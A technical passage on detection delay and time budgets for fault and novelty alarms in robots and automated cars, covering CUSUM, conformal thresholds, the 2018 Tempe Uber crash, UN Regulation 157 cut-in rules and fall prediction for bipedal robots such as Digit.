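|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 97 readings (1.9 s) | about 7 minutes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 readings (0.48 s) | 58 s |
| 2 | 2 | 6 readings (0.12 s) | 2.4 s |

Halving the shift makes the CUSUM delay four times as long. Learned detectors also tend to be slower when the fault is weaker. In *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots*, Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle (2023) trained a neural network to detect pushes that would make the humanoid robot Digit fall. The network took an average of 0.44 s to detect them in simulation and 0.99 s on the real robot. They attribute the difference to gentler pushes in the hardware tests.

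The formula is an approximation. *Quickest Change Detection* tests a refined version against simulations, using a shift of 1 and a related detector that treats the onset time as random. The refined formula gives a delay of 30.2 samples when false alarms are very rare and 10.3 when they are frequent, compared with 27.6 and 6.9 in simulation. The delay also varies from one fault to the next. For a shift of 1 at 50 Hz, its standard deviation is about 0.2 s, so a robot with 0.1 s to spare on average will often respond too late.

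Suppose the signal in the car approaching the fallen tree shifts by 1, and the car needs 0.2 s to respond after the alarm. The total delay is 0.68 s, and the car hits the tree at about 8 m/s. If the signal shifts by 2 instead, the total delay is 0.32 s and the car stops in time.

### Trading false alarms for speed

Accepting one false alarm a minute instead of one an hour shortens the delay for a shift of 1 only from 0.48 to 0.32 s, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. The car still hits the tree, though at only about 3 m/s. For the same reason, allowing just one false alarm every thousand hours raises the delay only to 0.76 s. Mungai and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for Digit, where raising the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut one model's false positive rate from 0.27 to zero and shortened the lead time by only 0.13 s.

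Better signals shorten the delay more. When two sensors have independent noise, their values of D add, so a second sensor that also shifts by 1 halves the delay to 0.24 s. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to detecting where a language model's text starts to contain false statements. Its signal combines 33 measurements and has an estimated D of 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). With a false alarm every 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens.

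### Correlated noise and unknown faults

Faster sampling shortens the delay, but often by less than the formula predicts. At 500 Hz, with the false alarm rate still at one an hour, the formula gives 29 readings for a shift of 1, or 0.06 s instead of 0.48 s. This assumes that each reading has independent noise. Real noise often comes from vibration or slow sensor drift, so a reading taken 2 ms after the last one mostly repeats the same error.

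For correlated readings, Xie and colleagues replace D with the long-run average evidence that each reading adds to the ones before it. Suppose that neighbouring readings have a correlation of ρ, which fades by the same factor with each further step. The average for a shift of δ is then

I = (δ²/2) · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.8 at 500 Hz, it is about 0.11 at 50 Hz. The delay is 0.60 s at 50 Hz and 0.52 s at 500 Hz, so taking readings ten times as often shortens it by only 0.08 s. A detector that treats the readings as independent counts the same noise several times, so it may seem faster but gives more false alarms.

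The designer of a CUSUM detector also needs to know what the fault will look like. A version designed for a shift of 1 adds x − 0.5 for each reading. If the actual shift is 2, each reading adds 1.5 on average, and detection takes 8 readings instead of 6. If the actual shift is 0.4, each reading adds −0.1 on average, so only a run of unusually high noise will trigger an alarm. Some faults do not change the average. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a degrading sensor mounting that vibrates more, which mainly widens the spread of the readings.

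One solution is to track several possible faults at once and use whichever has the most evidence. With ten candidates there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the threshold must rise by up to ln(10), or 2.3. For a shift of 1, that adds about 5 readings, or 0.09 s. A continuous range of possible faults usually has no simple update rule like CUSUM's. Xie and colleagues describe versions that save computation by using only a limited window of past readings.

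### What slows down a learned detector

A learned novelty detector turns images and joint positions into a score, which is another noisy signal. If the score hardly changes after a fault, D is small and detection is slow. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score may change very little when a fault is visible only on camera.

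Designers cannot calculate CUSUM's evidence for faults they have never recorded, so they combine scores over time in simpler ways. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, add up the scores in a sliding window. Just after a fault begins, the window still contains mostly normal scores. If the alarm requires a window average halfway between the normal and faulty levels, half the window must fill with faulty scores before the alarm goes off. For a window of 20 steps of 0.1 s each, that takes 1 s.

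Römer and colleagues also tried using only the latest score. This was slightly faster but flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up all scores since the start of the run was much slower, and it caught failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

The FIPER detector sounds an alarm only when two scores are high at once, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain actions. In a variant that needed only one high score, the average alarm came at 2% of the maximum run length instead of 30%, but the detector flagged 95% of successful runs instead of 35%. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead requires three high scores in a row. For one policy, each score covers ten robot steps, so the alarm comes at least 20 steps after the first high score.

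Smoothing has a similar effect. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their score for disagreement between successive action plans because a robot may change its plan once and still succeed. Each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new one. After a sudden jump, the smoothed score takes 7 updates to cover half the distance to its new level and 22 to cover 90%. If the robot plans every 0.1 s, the delays are 0.7 and 2.2 s.

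Their other score, the embedding distance from the training average, needs no smoothing, so it can pass its threshold on the first observation after a large shift. Like the single-reading threshold, though, it does not combine evidence across observations and may miss a small but lasting shift.

Ensembles require a lot of computation because they run several networks on the same input, treating disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison for this reason. They did time STAC, an existing detector that draws 256 possible action plans at each step and compares them with the previous ones. STAC took 1.45 s per step, nearly three times the car's 0.5 s budget, while their own learned score took about 0.04 s. Seligmann and colleagues warn that added latency can also disturb the robot's control and push it into unfamiliar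 states.

A detector that scores each new plan must also wait for the policy to make one. If the policy carries out eight actions at 10 Hz before planning again, a fault that starts just after one plan can't affect the score until the next plan, up to 0.8 s later.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Many learned detectors get their thresholds from conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the designers record some successful runs, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold from these maxima. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest of their maxima. A new successful run under the same conditions is no more likely to have the highest score than any of the other 19, so the chance that it ever triggers a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

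The false-alarm limit applies to each run. If runs last 30 s, a 5% limit allows one false alarm every 10 minutes of successful operation. To guarantee no more than one an hour, the limit must be 1 in 120, which requires at least 119 successful calibration runs.

The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector will catch or how soon, so a detector that never sounds an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues state that their version covers the ability to recognise successes, "not failures".

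A detector that catches every failure may still be useless as a warning. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated a clock that used no sensor data in the same way as FIPER. The clock raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than successful runs normally do. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly) of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. As in the data from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run continued until the time limit, so elapsed time alone was enough to identify failures. On a measure that penalises late alarms, the clock was not significantly better than FIPER on any of the five tasks.

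The type of threshold also affects the delay. A constant threshold must be above almost every score from successful runs at any stage, which makes it too high for stages where scores are normally low. Römer and colleagues also tested a threshold that varies over the run. With it, the average alarm came at 30% of the maximum run length instead of 45%, and the share of failures caught rose from 59% to 91%. However, the false-alarm guarantee does not cover this threshold, and the share of successful runs flagged rose from 13% to 35%.

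The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, but a novelty detector is most needed when they don't. Xu and colleagues had one robot try to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar object, and another try to wipe up a spill with a towel in a new colour. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most detectors did worse in these tests, and in some cases they flagged almost every successful run.

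Published detection times can be misleading too. Römer et al. and Xu et al. measure from the start of the run instead of from fault onset, so a low figure may mean only that the fault came early. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages only over failures that the monitor caught, so missing the failures that take longest to detect can lower the average.

### Faults that grow or come and go

An abrupt fault, which is a sudden, lasting jump, is the easiest kind to analyse. Mungai and colleagues also consider incipient faults, which grow slowly, and intermittent faults, which come and go.

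For an incipient fault, suppose that the average reading drifts by 0.1 standard deviations per second. The evidence per reading grows with the square of the shift, so there is almost none at first. The total after t seconds is

50 × 0.1² × t³/6

This reaches 12.1 after 5.3 s, when the shift is still only about half a standard deviation. That is the delay for a detector that knows the exact rate of drift, so a real detector would take longer.

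When a fault is intermittent, CUSUM loses evidence during the gaps. If a shift of 1 lasts for 5 readings out of every 20, the total rises by 2.5 on average during those 5 readings. The next 15 normal readings are enough to lower it by 7.5, so it is usually back near zero before the fault returns.

Using separate detectors for abrupt and incipient faults can increase lead time. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* uses one detector for each, and a third program to identify which kind of fault is present. Although identifying an abrupt fault took 0.07 s, average lead time was 0.05 to 0.06 s longer than with a single detector for both.

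### How a controller hides a fault

Feedback control makes faults harder to detect because it corrects the deviations that reveal them. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* describes this masking as one of the main difficulties in predicting falls early. If a balancing controller removes 80% of the tilt that a fault would cause, a shift of 1 becomes 0.2. D is then 25 times smaller, and CUSUM's delay rises from 0.48 s to 12 s.

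Many controllers also use integral control, which keeps increasing the correction for as long as an error remains. This can hide a growing fault almost completely. Suppose that one of a drone's motors slowly weakens. The lost thrust grows at rate r, and the controller increases its correction at k times the tilt. The tilt settles where the two rates match:

tilt = r/k

The tilt depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it has become. If the drone needs half of the motor's original maximum thrust to hover, and the maximum falls by one percentage point per second, the drone can hover almost level for 50 s. By then the motor is running at full power, so the controller cannot correct any further and the drone starts to tip over. A detector that monitors only tilt therefore gets its first strong evidence when there is little or no time left to recover.

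The recoverable set has been shrinking. After 40 s the motor can produce 60% of its original maximum thrust and hovering requires 50%, which leaves 10 percentage points for recovering from a gust, compared with 50 at the start. The drone is still almost level, but the motor command has risen from 50% to 83% of full power, so a detector that also monitors motor commands could have raised the alarm much earlier.

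## Automated cars on the road: the 2018 Tempe crash and the UN lane-keeping rule

The delays in the fallen-tree example were invented, but real delays can be calculated from the data log of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

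### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the system registered as the car approached at about 20 m/s (45 mph):

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system labels her a vehicle outside the car's path |
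| 5.2 s | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown object, which the system assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 s | New label: vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 s | Still a vehicle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown |
| 2.6 s | New label: bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 s | Still a bicycle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
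| 1.5 s | New label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | New label: bicycle, fully in the car's path. The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 s | Impact at 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

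The sensors picked up the pedestrian early, but the software took another 4.4 s to detect the danger to her. Each time it changed her object label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her sideways movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted the usual behaviour for that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane normally meant continuing along that lane. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

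### When braking would still have worked

Adding up the logged speeds gives the car's distance from the point of impact. At 1.2 s before impact, it was about 22 m away and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that stretch of road. The braking formula then gives a stopping distance of

19.3²/(2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 m

On these figures, full braking had to begin at least about 1.1 s before impact to prevent the crash, and the system recognised the emergency just before then. The margin is too small to tell whether braking on recognition would have been enough, because the distance calculated from the logged speeds differs by about 2 m from the NTSB's figure for an earlier moment. Real brakes also take time to build up force.

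Uber's system could not use the full braking force anyway. It was limited to 7 m/s², and it could increase the deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² every second, so it needed 1.4 s to reach its limit. Counting the first radar detection as fault onset, the time budgets are:

| Braking | Last useful moment before impact | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s² immediately | 1.1 s | 4.5 s |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 1.5 s | 4.1 s |
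| 7 m/s², built up gradually | 2.2 s | 3.4 s |

The detection delay was 4.4 s, so Uber's fallback was already 1 s too late when the system recognised the emergency. The suppression period then made it 2 s too late.

The NTSB puts the deadline for maximum braking earlier, at about 2 s before impact. It appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1 s stopping time from the time to impact. But a car braking steadily to a halt takes twice as long to cover its stopping distance as it would at constant speed, so full braking 2 s before impact would have stopped the car about 16 m short of the point of impact.

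These calculations assume a dry road and require the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian's path. The second condition is stricter than necessary because she was walking, and a car that only slowed down might have passed behind her.

### Suppressing the brakes and relying on the operator

Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If braking within the allowed limit could still prevent a collision after that second, the system braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

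Removing the suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly. If the system had started braking 1.2 s before impact with its gradual build-up, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 15.5 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s. With a build-up four times as fast, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s. After the crash, Uber adopted that faster build-up, removed the suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the stopping distance is less than a third of that at 45 mph.

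No alert sounded when the suppression began, so the design relied on the operator to notice the hazard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 s to 1 s before impact. After looking up, she took about 1 s to start steering and 1.7 s to brake. Even an alert at the start of the suppression period would probably have come too late for her.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight were among the contributing factors. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. It also concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. If a fallback depends on a person noticing the hazard without an alert, its response delay has no upper limit.

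### The cut-in rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which European and many other countries apply, specifies how quickly an automated car must react. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed without further input from the driver. These systems can operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

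One requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead at constant speed. The time to collision, TTC, is the gap divided by the closing speed v_rel. The automated car must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The TTC applies at the moment when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by the closing speed turns the times into distances:

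gap > v_rel²/(2 × 6 m/s²) + v_rel × 0.35 s

This is the braking boundary for the fallen tree, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a total delay of 0.35 s. The closing speed replaces the car's own speed because the automated car only has to slow down to match the other vehicle's speed.

Suppose a lorry travelling at 80 km/h cuts in front of an automated car travelling at 130 km/h. The closing speed is 13.9 m/s, so the threshold is 1.16 + 0.35 = 1.51 s, or a gap of 21 m. If the lorry cuts in closer than that, this rule no longer requires the car to avoid a collision.

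The 0.35 s has to cover the time the brakes take to build up force. In one of the regulation's models of a careful human driver, deceleration increases by 12.65 m/s² every second. At that rate, braking takes 0.47 s to reach 6 m/s², which adds about as much stopping distance as a delay of 0.24 s. That leaves only 0.11 s for all other delays. Stronger brakes would allow a much longer total delay in the lorry example, 0.74 s at 9 m/s².

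The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before its wheel reaches the reference point. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² has at least 1.07 s from the start of that movement to detect the cut-in and respond.

The formula comes from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page that tracks changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements, and none of their summaries mentions the cut-in rule. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One of them, draft regulation 185, is not yet in force, and in a notice dated 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to it. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)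 would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation from R157.

### Ten seconds for the driver

Under the regulation, a lane keeping system can also issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The system keeps driving in the meantime and must make the warning more insistent within 4 s. If the driver does not respond, the system starts braking to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 s after the demand began. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in those 10 s and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s².

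These 10 s are a minimum waiting time, not a measurement of how fast people respond. In the one takeover measured in the Tempe log, about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control 3 s after an alert that the driving system was disengaging. In the lorry example, the car would close 42 m in that time, twice the available gap. One takeover is not enough to establish how quickly drivers usually respond, but even the roughly 1 s she took to start steering after looking up is nearly three times the 0.35 s in the cut-in rule.

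The regulation's models of a careful driver assume faster reactions. One model allows 0.4 s to perceive the risk and a further 0.75 s before braking begins, but it assumes the driver is already watching the road. It starts timing when the other car has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, which is earlier than the cut-in rule's 0.35 s begins, so its delays are not directly comparable with that figure.

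For this reason, the UN rule requires the system, rather than the driver, to handle cut-ins. When avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It may delay handing control to the driver until the danger has passed.

A human fallback suits hazards that the system can detect well in advance or manage until the driver is ready, such as a motorway exit, roadworks, worsening weather or missing lane markings. For a planned event such as an exit, the system must issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over, early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation also requires a transition demand when a load falls from a truck. But if the load lands just ahead, the system must brake or steer first, and the driver can only take over afterwards.

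This arrangement is awkward for novelty alarms, because a system that may be misinterpreting the road has to keep driving while the driver gets ready. The regulation allows an immediate stop after a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane keeping system, but an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily a failure. A separate braking system that does not rely on the same perception could protect the car until the driver takes over.

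The system must also check that the driver is available, using signs such as eye blinks, head movements or use of the controls. At least two of these signs must have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 s. If they have not, a warning can continue for up to 15 s before the system must issue a transition demand. These checks can establish that someone is able to take over within several seconds, but not that the person is watching the road closely enough to handle a cut-in.

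### Do driving monitors leave enough time to brake?

Volvo had equipped the Tempe car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 s before the original time of impact. Automatic braking began 1.4 s before it, only 0.3 s before the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car in time. The warning alone would have given the driver 1.4 s to start braking, less than the 1.7 s the operator took to do so after looking up.

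With automatic braking and no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and an impact below 10 mph would require the system to reduce the car's speed by more than 30 mph, while the NTSB gives its maximum reduction as 28 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model, which either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

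Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, six months after it happened. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 s before that time. The detection delay fell from 4.4 s to 1.1 s, and the car avoided the crash in the simulation. However, Uber had changed the software after studying this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly it would recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

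Both simulations test whether a system recognises a pedestrian in time. A novelty detector could raise an alarm when the system keeps changing an object's label. In Tempe, the label had changed twice by 4.2 s before impact. An alarm at that point would have left 2 s to start even Uber's gradual braking. Whether such an alarm is practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects also change.

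Studies of novelty detectors in cars usually report accuracy but not timing, so there is little direct evidence on timing. A test would need to record when the hazard began, when the alarm sounded and when it became too late to avoid a crash by braking. It would also need to measure the false alarm rate in ordinary driving.

Such a test could be demanding under the cut-in rule. One false alarm an hour would mean needless emergency braking every 130 km at motorway speed. At one false alarm every thousand hours, the CUSUM detector takes an average of 0.76 s to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The brakes take another 0.24 s to build up, for a total of 1.00 s, and the rule allows 1.07 s from the start of the other vehicle's sideways movement. The average margin is only 0.07 s, so many alarms would still come too late. If the signal shifted by two standard deviations, detection would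 take about 0.19 s on average, leaving more than half a second to spare.

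## Legged robots: predicting a fall and preventing it

Stopping usually makes a car safe, but a two-legged robot can still fall after it stops moving, because its weight sits high above a small base. After a hard push, it normally has to take a step, and the foot must land before the body has tipped too far. The time it has to recover therefore depends on how fast its body tips over the foot it is standing on.

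### A pendulum tipping over its foot

The simplest model of this is the linear inverted pendulum. It treats the robot as a single mass that stays at a constant height h, on a weightless leg that can change length. Let x be the horizontal distance from the foot to the mass, and v the speed of the mass. The mass accelerates away from the foot, and the acceleration grows with the distance:

acceleration = ω²x, with ω = √(g/h)

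Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a mass at 0.9 m, ω is 3.3 per second.

A robot leaning far forward may be safe if it is swinging back, and an upright one may be about to fall if it is moving fast. The capture point combines position and speed in one number:

ξ = x + v/ω

If the robot could put its foot on this point at once and keep it there, the mass would come to rest directly above it. Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, a thesis made up of papers written with Jerry Pratt and others, derives how the point moves. While the foot stays where it is, the capture point moves away from it exponentially:

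ξ(t) = ξ(0) · e^(ωt)

The distance doubles every 0.21 s at a height of 0.9 m and every 0.15 s at half that height, so a small robot has less time to recover than a tall one.

Suppose a push gives a standing robot a speed v while its mass is still directly above the foot. The capture point jumps to v/ω. The robot can step up to L = 0.6 m, and the step takes 0.4 s. It can stop in one step only if the capture point is still within reach when the foot lands, so

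time budget = (1/ω) · ln(ωL/v) − step time

The step time is subtracted from the budget because the step is part of the fallback movement. The response delay ends when the motors start to swing the leg, before the step is complete.

A push of 0.2 m/s puts the capture point 6 cm from the foot. The capture point takes 0.69 s to reach 0.6 m, which leaves 0.29 s for detection and response. A push of 0.4 m/s leaves 0.08 s, enough for four sensor readings at 50 per second, but the motors also need part of that time. Above 0.53 m/s, no time is left for detection and response.

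Because of the logarithm, doubling the push shortens the time left by 0.21 s, however hard the original push. For the same reason, a longer reach helps only a little. Stepping 0.7 m instead of 0.6 m adds 0.05 s, whereas taking the step in 0.3 s instead of 0.4 s adds the full 0.1 s.

The exponential growth also makes it inaccurate to estimate the time left by dividing the remaining margin by the current rate of approach, which worked fairly well for the car. A single step can prevent a fall only while the capture point is within 16 cm of the foot. Just after a push of 0.2 m/s, the capture point is 10 cm short of that limit and moving toward it at 0.2 m/s, so the estimate gives 0.5 s. The actual time is 0.29 s because the capture point speeds up as it approaches the limit.

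### More steps and longer feet

A robot that cannot stop in one step may manage it in two. Koolen calls a state N-step capturable if the robot can come to a stop without falling in N steps or fewer. Let d_N be the greatest distance between foot and capture point from which N steps are enough. Each step lets the capture point drift for one step time and then moves the foot up to L closer to it, so

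d_N = (d_(N−1) + L) · e^(−ω · step time), with d_0 = 0

For the robot in the example, d_1 is 16 cm, d_2 is 20 cm, and no number of steps raises it above 22 cm. The budgets are:

| Speed after the push | One step | Two steps | Any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.50 s | 0.58 s | 0.60 s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.29 s | 0.37 s | 0.39 s |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.08 s | 0.16 s | 0.18 s |
| 0.6 m/s | none | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |

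A second step adds 0.07 s, and all further steps together add 0.02 s. The thesis suggests that if a robot needs many steps to stop, it may be better to let it fall and switch to a controller that protects it.

The pendulum described so far stands on a point. A real foot has length, so the ankle motor can shift the pressure towards the toes, which slows the tipping. Koolen shows that the robot can stay up without stepping as long as the capture point is under the foot. Once the capture point has left the foot, the robot has to step to recover.

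If the toes reach 10 cm ahead of the ankle, the robot can absorb the 0.2 m/s push by pressing down with them. The 0.4 m/s push puts the capture point 2 cm beyond the toes, so the robot still has to step. But the capture point moves away more slowly when the pressure is at the toes than when it is at the ankle, because the toes are closer to it. If the controller shifts the pressure to the toes at once, and the landing foot can use its length in the same way, the budget grows from 0.08 s to 0.61 s.

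The time left to recover depends heavily on what the original controller does between the push and the alarm. A working ankle response adds half a second, but it also hides the fault. If the fault is in the ankle or the controller, the robot has only 0.08 s.

### Why a whole robot is harder to calculate

For walking, the viability kernel is the set of states from which a robot can avoid falling. Wieber (2002) brought the idea to legged robots in *On the stability of walking systems* because the usual measures of stability wrongly count tipping over the edge of a foot as instability, though people tip over their toes at every normal step. Wieber argued that the main requirement is to avoid falling, which means staying inside the kernel.

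Wieber also concluded that the distance to the edge of this set is probably impossible to compute for a real walking machine. The set of states from which a particular controller can recover is more relevant to what the robot will do, but Wieber expected it to be just as hard to compute. Koolen's capturable states are a practical substitute. They leave out only the states from which a robot could avoid falling but could never come to a stop.

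The boundary is also irregular in a detailed simulation. Kalyanakrishnan and Goswami (2010), in *Predicting Falls of a Humanoid Robot through Machine Learning*, repeatedly pushed a simulated 42 kg humanoid from the same starting state, steadily increasing the force. It stayed up below 52 N and fell at 54 N, but it also stayed up at every force from 74 to 82 N. The falls went forwards, backwards and sideways. Part of the reason may be that the balance controller widens the robot's stance only when momentum passes a fixed threshold.

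A simple limit on tilt or speed will be wrong for some pushes. Kalyanakrishnan and Goswami instead trained a classifier on recorded falls. The early part of a fall looks much like a stumble the robot recovers from, a difficulty that recurs in later work. Training on those early moments produced more false alarms, so they left some of that data out and accepted a shorter lead time. They also required several consistent predictions in a row before raising an alarm. A false alarm can itself cause a fall, because it replaces a balance controller that was working.

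### Predicting falls of the Digit robot

Digit, made by Agility Robotics, is a two-legged robot about 1.6 m tall that weighs 48 kg. Mungai and colleagues built a system to predict when Digit will fall from a standing position. They simulated abrupt faults as pushes lasting 0.075 s, and incipient faults as a weaker force that builds up and then holds for a second. Intermittent faults consisted of two disturbances, and only the second could be strong enough to make the robot fall.

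The standing controller can absorb an abrupt push of up to 207 N. If the robot's whole mass moved together, this push would change its speed by about 0.32 m/s, which is close to the largest change the pendulum with a 10 cm foot can withstand without stepping. The hardest simulated pushes were twice as strong.

The predictor is a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for local patterns in a sequence. It receives the last ten measurements of the centre of mass and of the joints that tilt the body forwards and backwards, sampled 40 times a second. One part of the network detects faults that will lead to a fall, and two others estimate how long the fall will take. In training, every window of ten measurements after the start of such a fault counted as a positive example, which encourages early alarms.

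The weak pushes that take longest to detect also leave more time to recover. In one simulated run with a 224 N push, just above what the controller can absorb, the predictor took 2.40 s to recognise the coming fall, and the robot then took another 2.95 s to fall. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, which used a simpler simulated robot, also found longer lead times for slow faults. When a detector was trained separately on each fault type, the average lead time was 0.46 s for abrupt faults and 0.91 s for incipient (slowly developing) ones.

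Both projects required a lead time of at least 0.2 s, based on what earlier reflex movements needed. This is a weak test of whether the robot can stay up, because on Digit the lead time runs until the centre of mass is below 10% of its original height, when the robot is practically on the ground. The pendulum's step alone takes 0.4 s, so an alarm 0.2 s before the end of a fall would come much too late for that step.

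The recovery rate, which measures how often a fallback keeps the robot up after an alarm, is better evidence. Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), in *Standing Tall*, ran the predictor live in simulation on 200 tests with abrupt and incipient pushes. After an alarm, the robot switched to the manufacturer's own controller, which includes a strategy for preventing falls. The results were:

| Measure | Result |
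|---|---|
| Average detection delay | 0.42 s |
| Average lead time | 1.17 s |
| False alarms | none |
| Falls prevented by switching | 97% |

The network took about 4 ms per prediction, so computation time hardly affected the result. The predictor's estimate of the lead time averaged 1.14 s.

Switching prevented 97% of falls, and in those cases the slack must have been positive. The average detection delay of 0.42 s was short enough, even though the model of a pendulum on a point foot gives a much shorter budget for pushes of this size. Digit's ankles lengthen the budget because they keep working after the push, as do the slow pushes that the tests included alongside sudden ones. The average does not show how much time was left after the hardest pushes.

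Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran the predictor on the real robot. It raised an alarm for four of eight abrupt pushes and three of six slow ones, with an average predicted lead time of 1.04 s. They had no force sensor to record when each push began, so they could not measure the detection delay. The recovery controller took over after every alarm, so they could not tell which of the seven alarms were false. The hardware test confirms that the software runs fast enough, but the recovery rate comes only from simulation.

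### Pushes from other directions

All the training pushes hit the middle of the robot's back. Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested the predictor on simulated pushes at 16 points on the front, back and sides, some of them at an angle. The false alarm rate rose from zero to 8% overall, and to 13% for pushes from the side. The network was not trained on them, and its inputs describe only forward and backward movement.

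The estimate of the time left before a fall degraded more. For falls due within a second, its largest error rose from 0.09 s to 2.41 s with angled pushes from all sides. A robot that used this estimate to choose its fallback could start a recovery it has no time to finish, or give up on one that would have worked.

Further training on side pushes brought the false alarm rate back to between zero and 0.3% and cut the largest timing error to 0.32 s. But the average detection delay rose from about 0.42 s to 0.59 s, and the average lead time fell from about 1.4 s to 1.2 s, still far above the required 0.2 s.

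This clearly meets the lead-time requirement, but whether the robot can still recover is less certain. In the pendulum model, an extra 0.17 s lets the capture point drift 75% further from the foot. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured the 97% recovery rate only with the original detector and pushes on the back, not after the retraining or for pushes from other directions.

### Learning which states a balancing controller can save

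The Digit predictor learns whether the robot will fall under its current controller, but slack depends on whether the fallback could still help. The monitor that Feng and colleagues published in October 2026 assesses this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, using one fixed balancing controller that tries to bring the robot to a standstill as the fallback. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the same idea to an emergency stop by learning the states from which a fixed stopping routine can safely reach a stable pose.

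Feng and colleagues define a function g(x) that is zero or below when the robot is upright and almost still, and rises towards 1 as it gets further from that condition. The value of a state is then

V(x) = average over possible runs of [ min over the next 3 s of g(x(t)) ]

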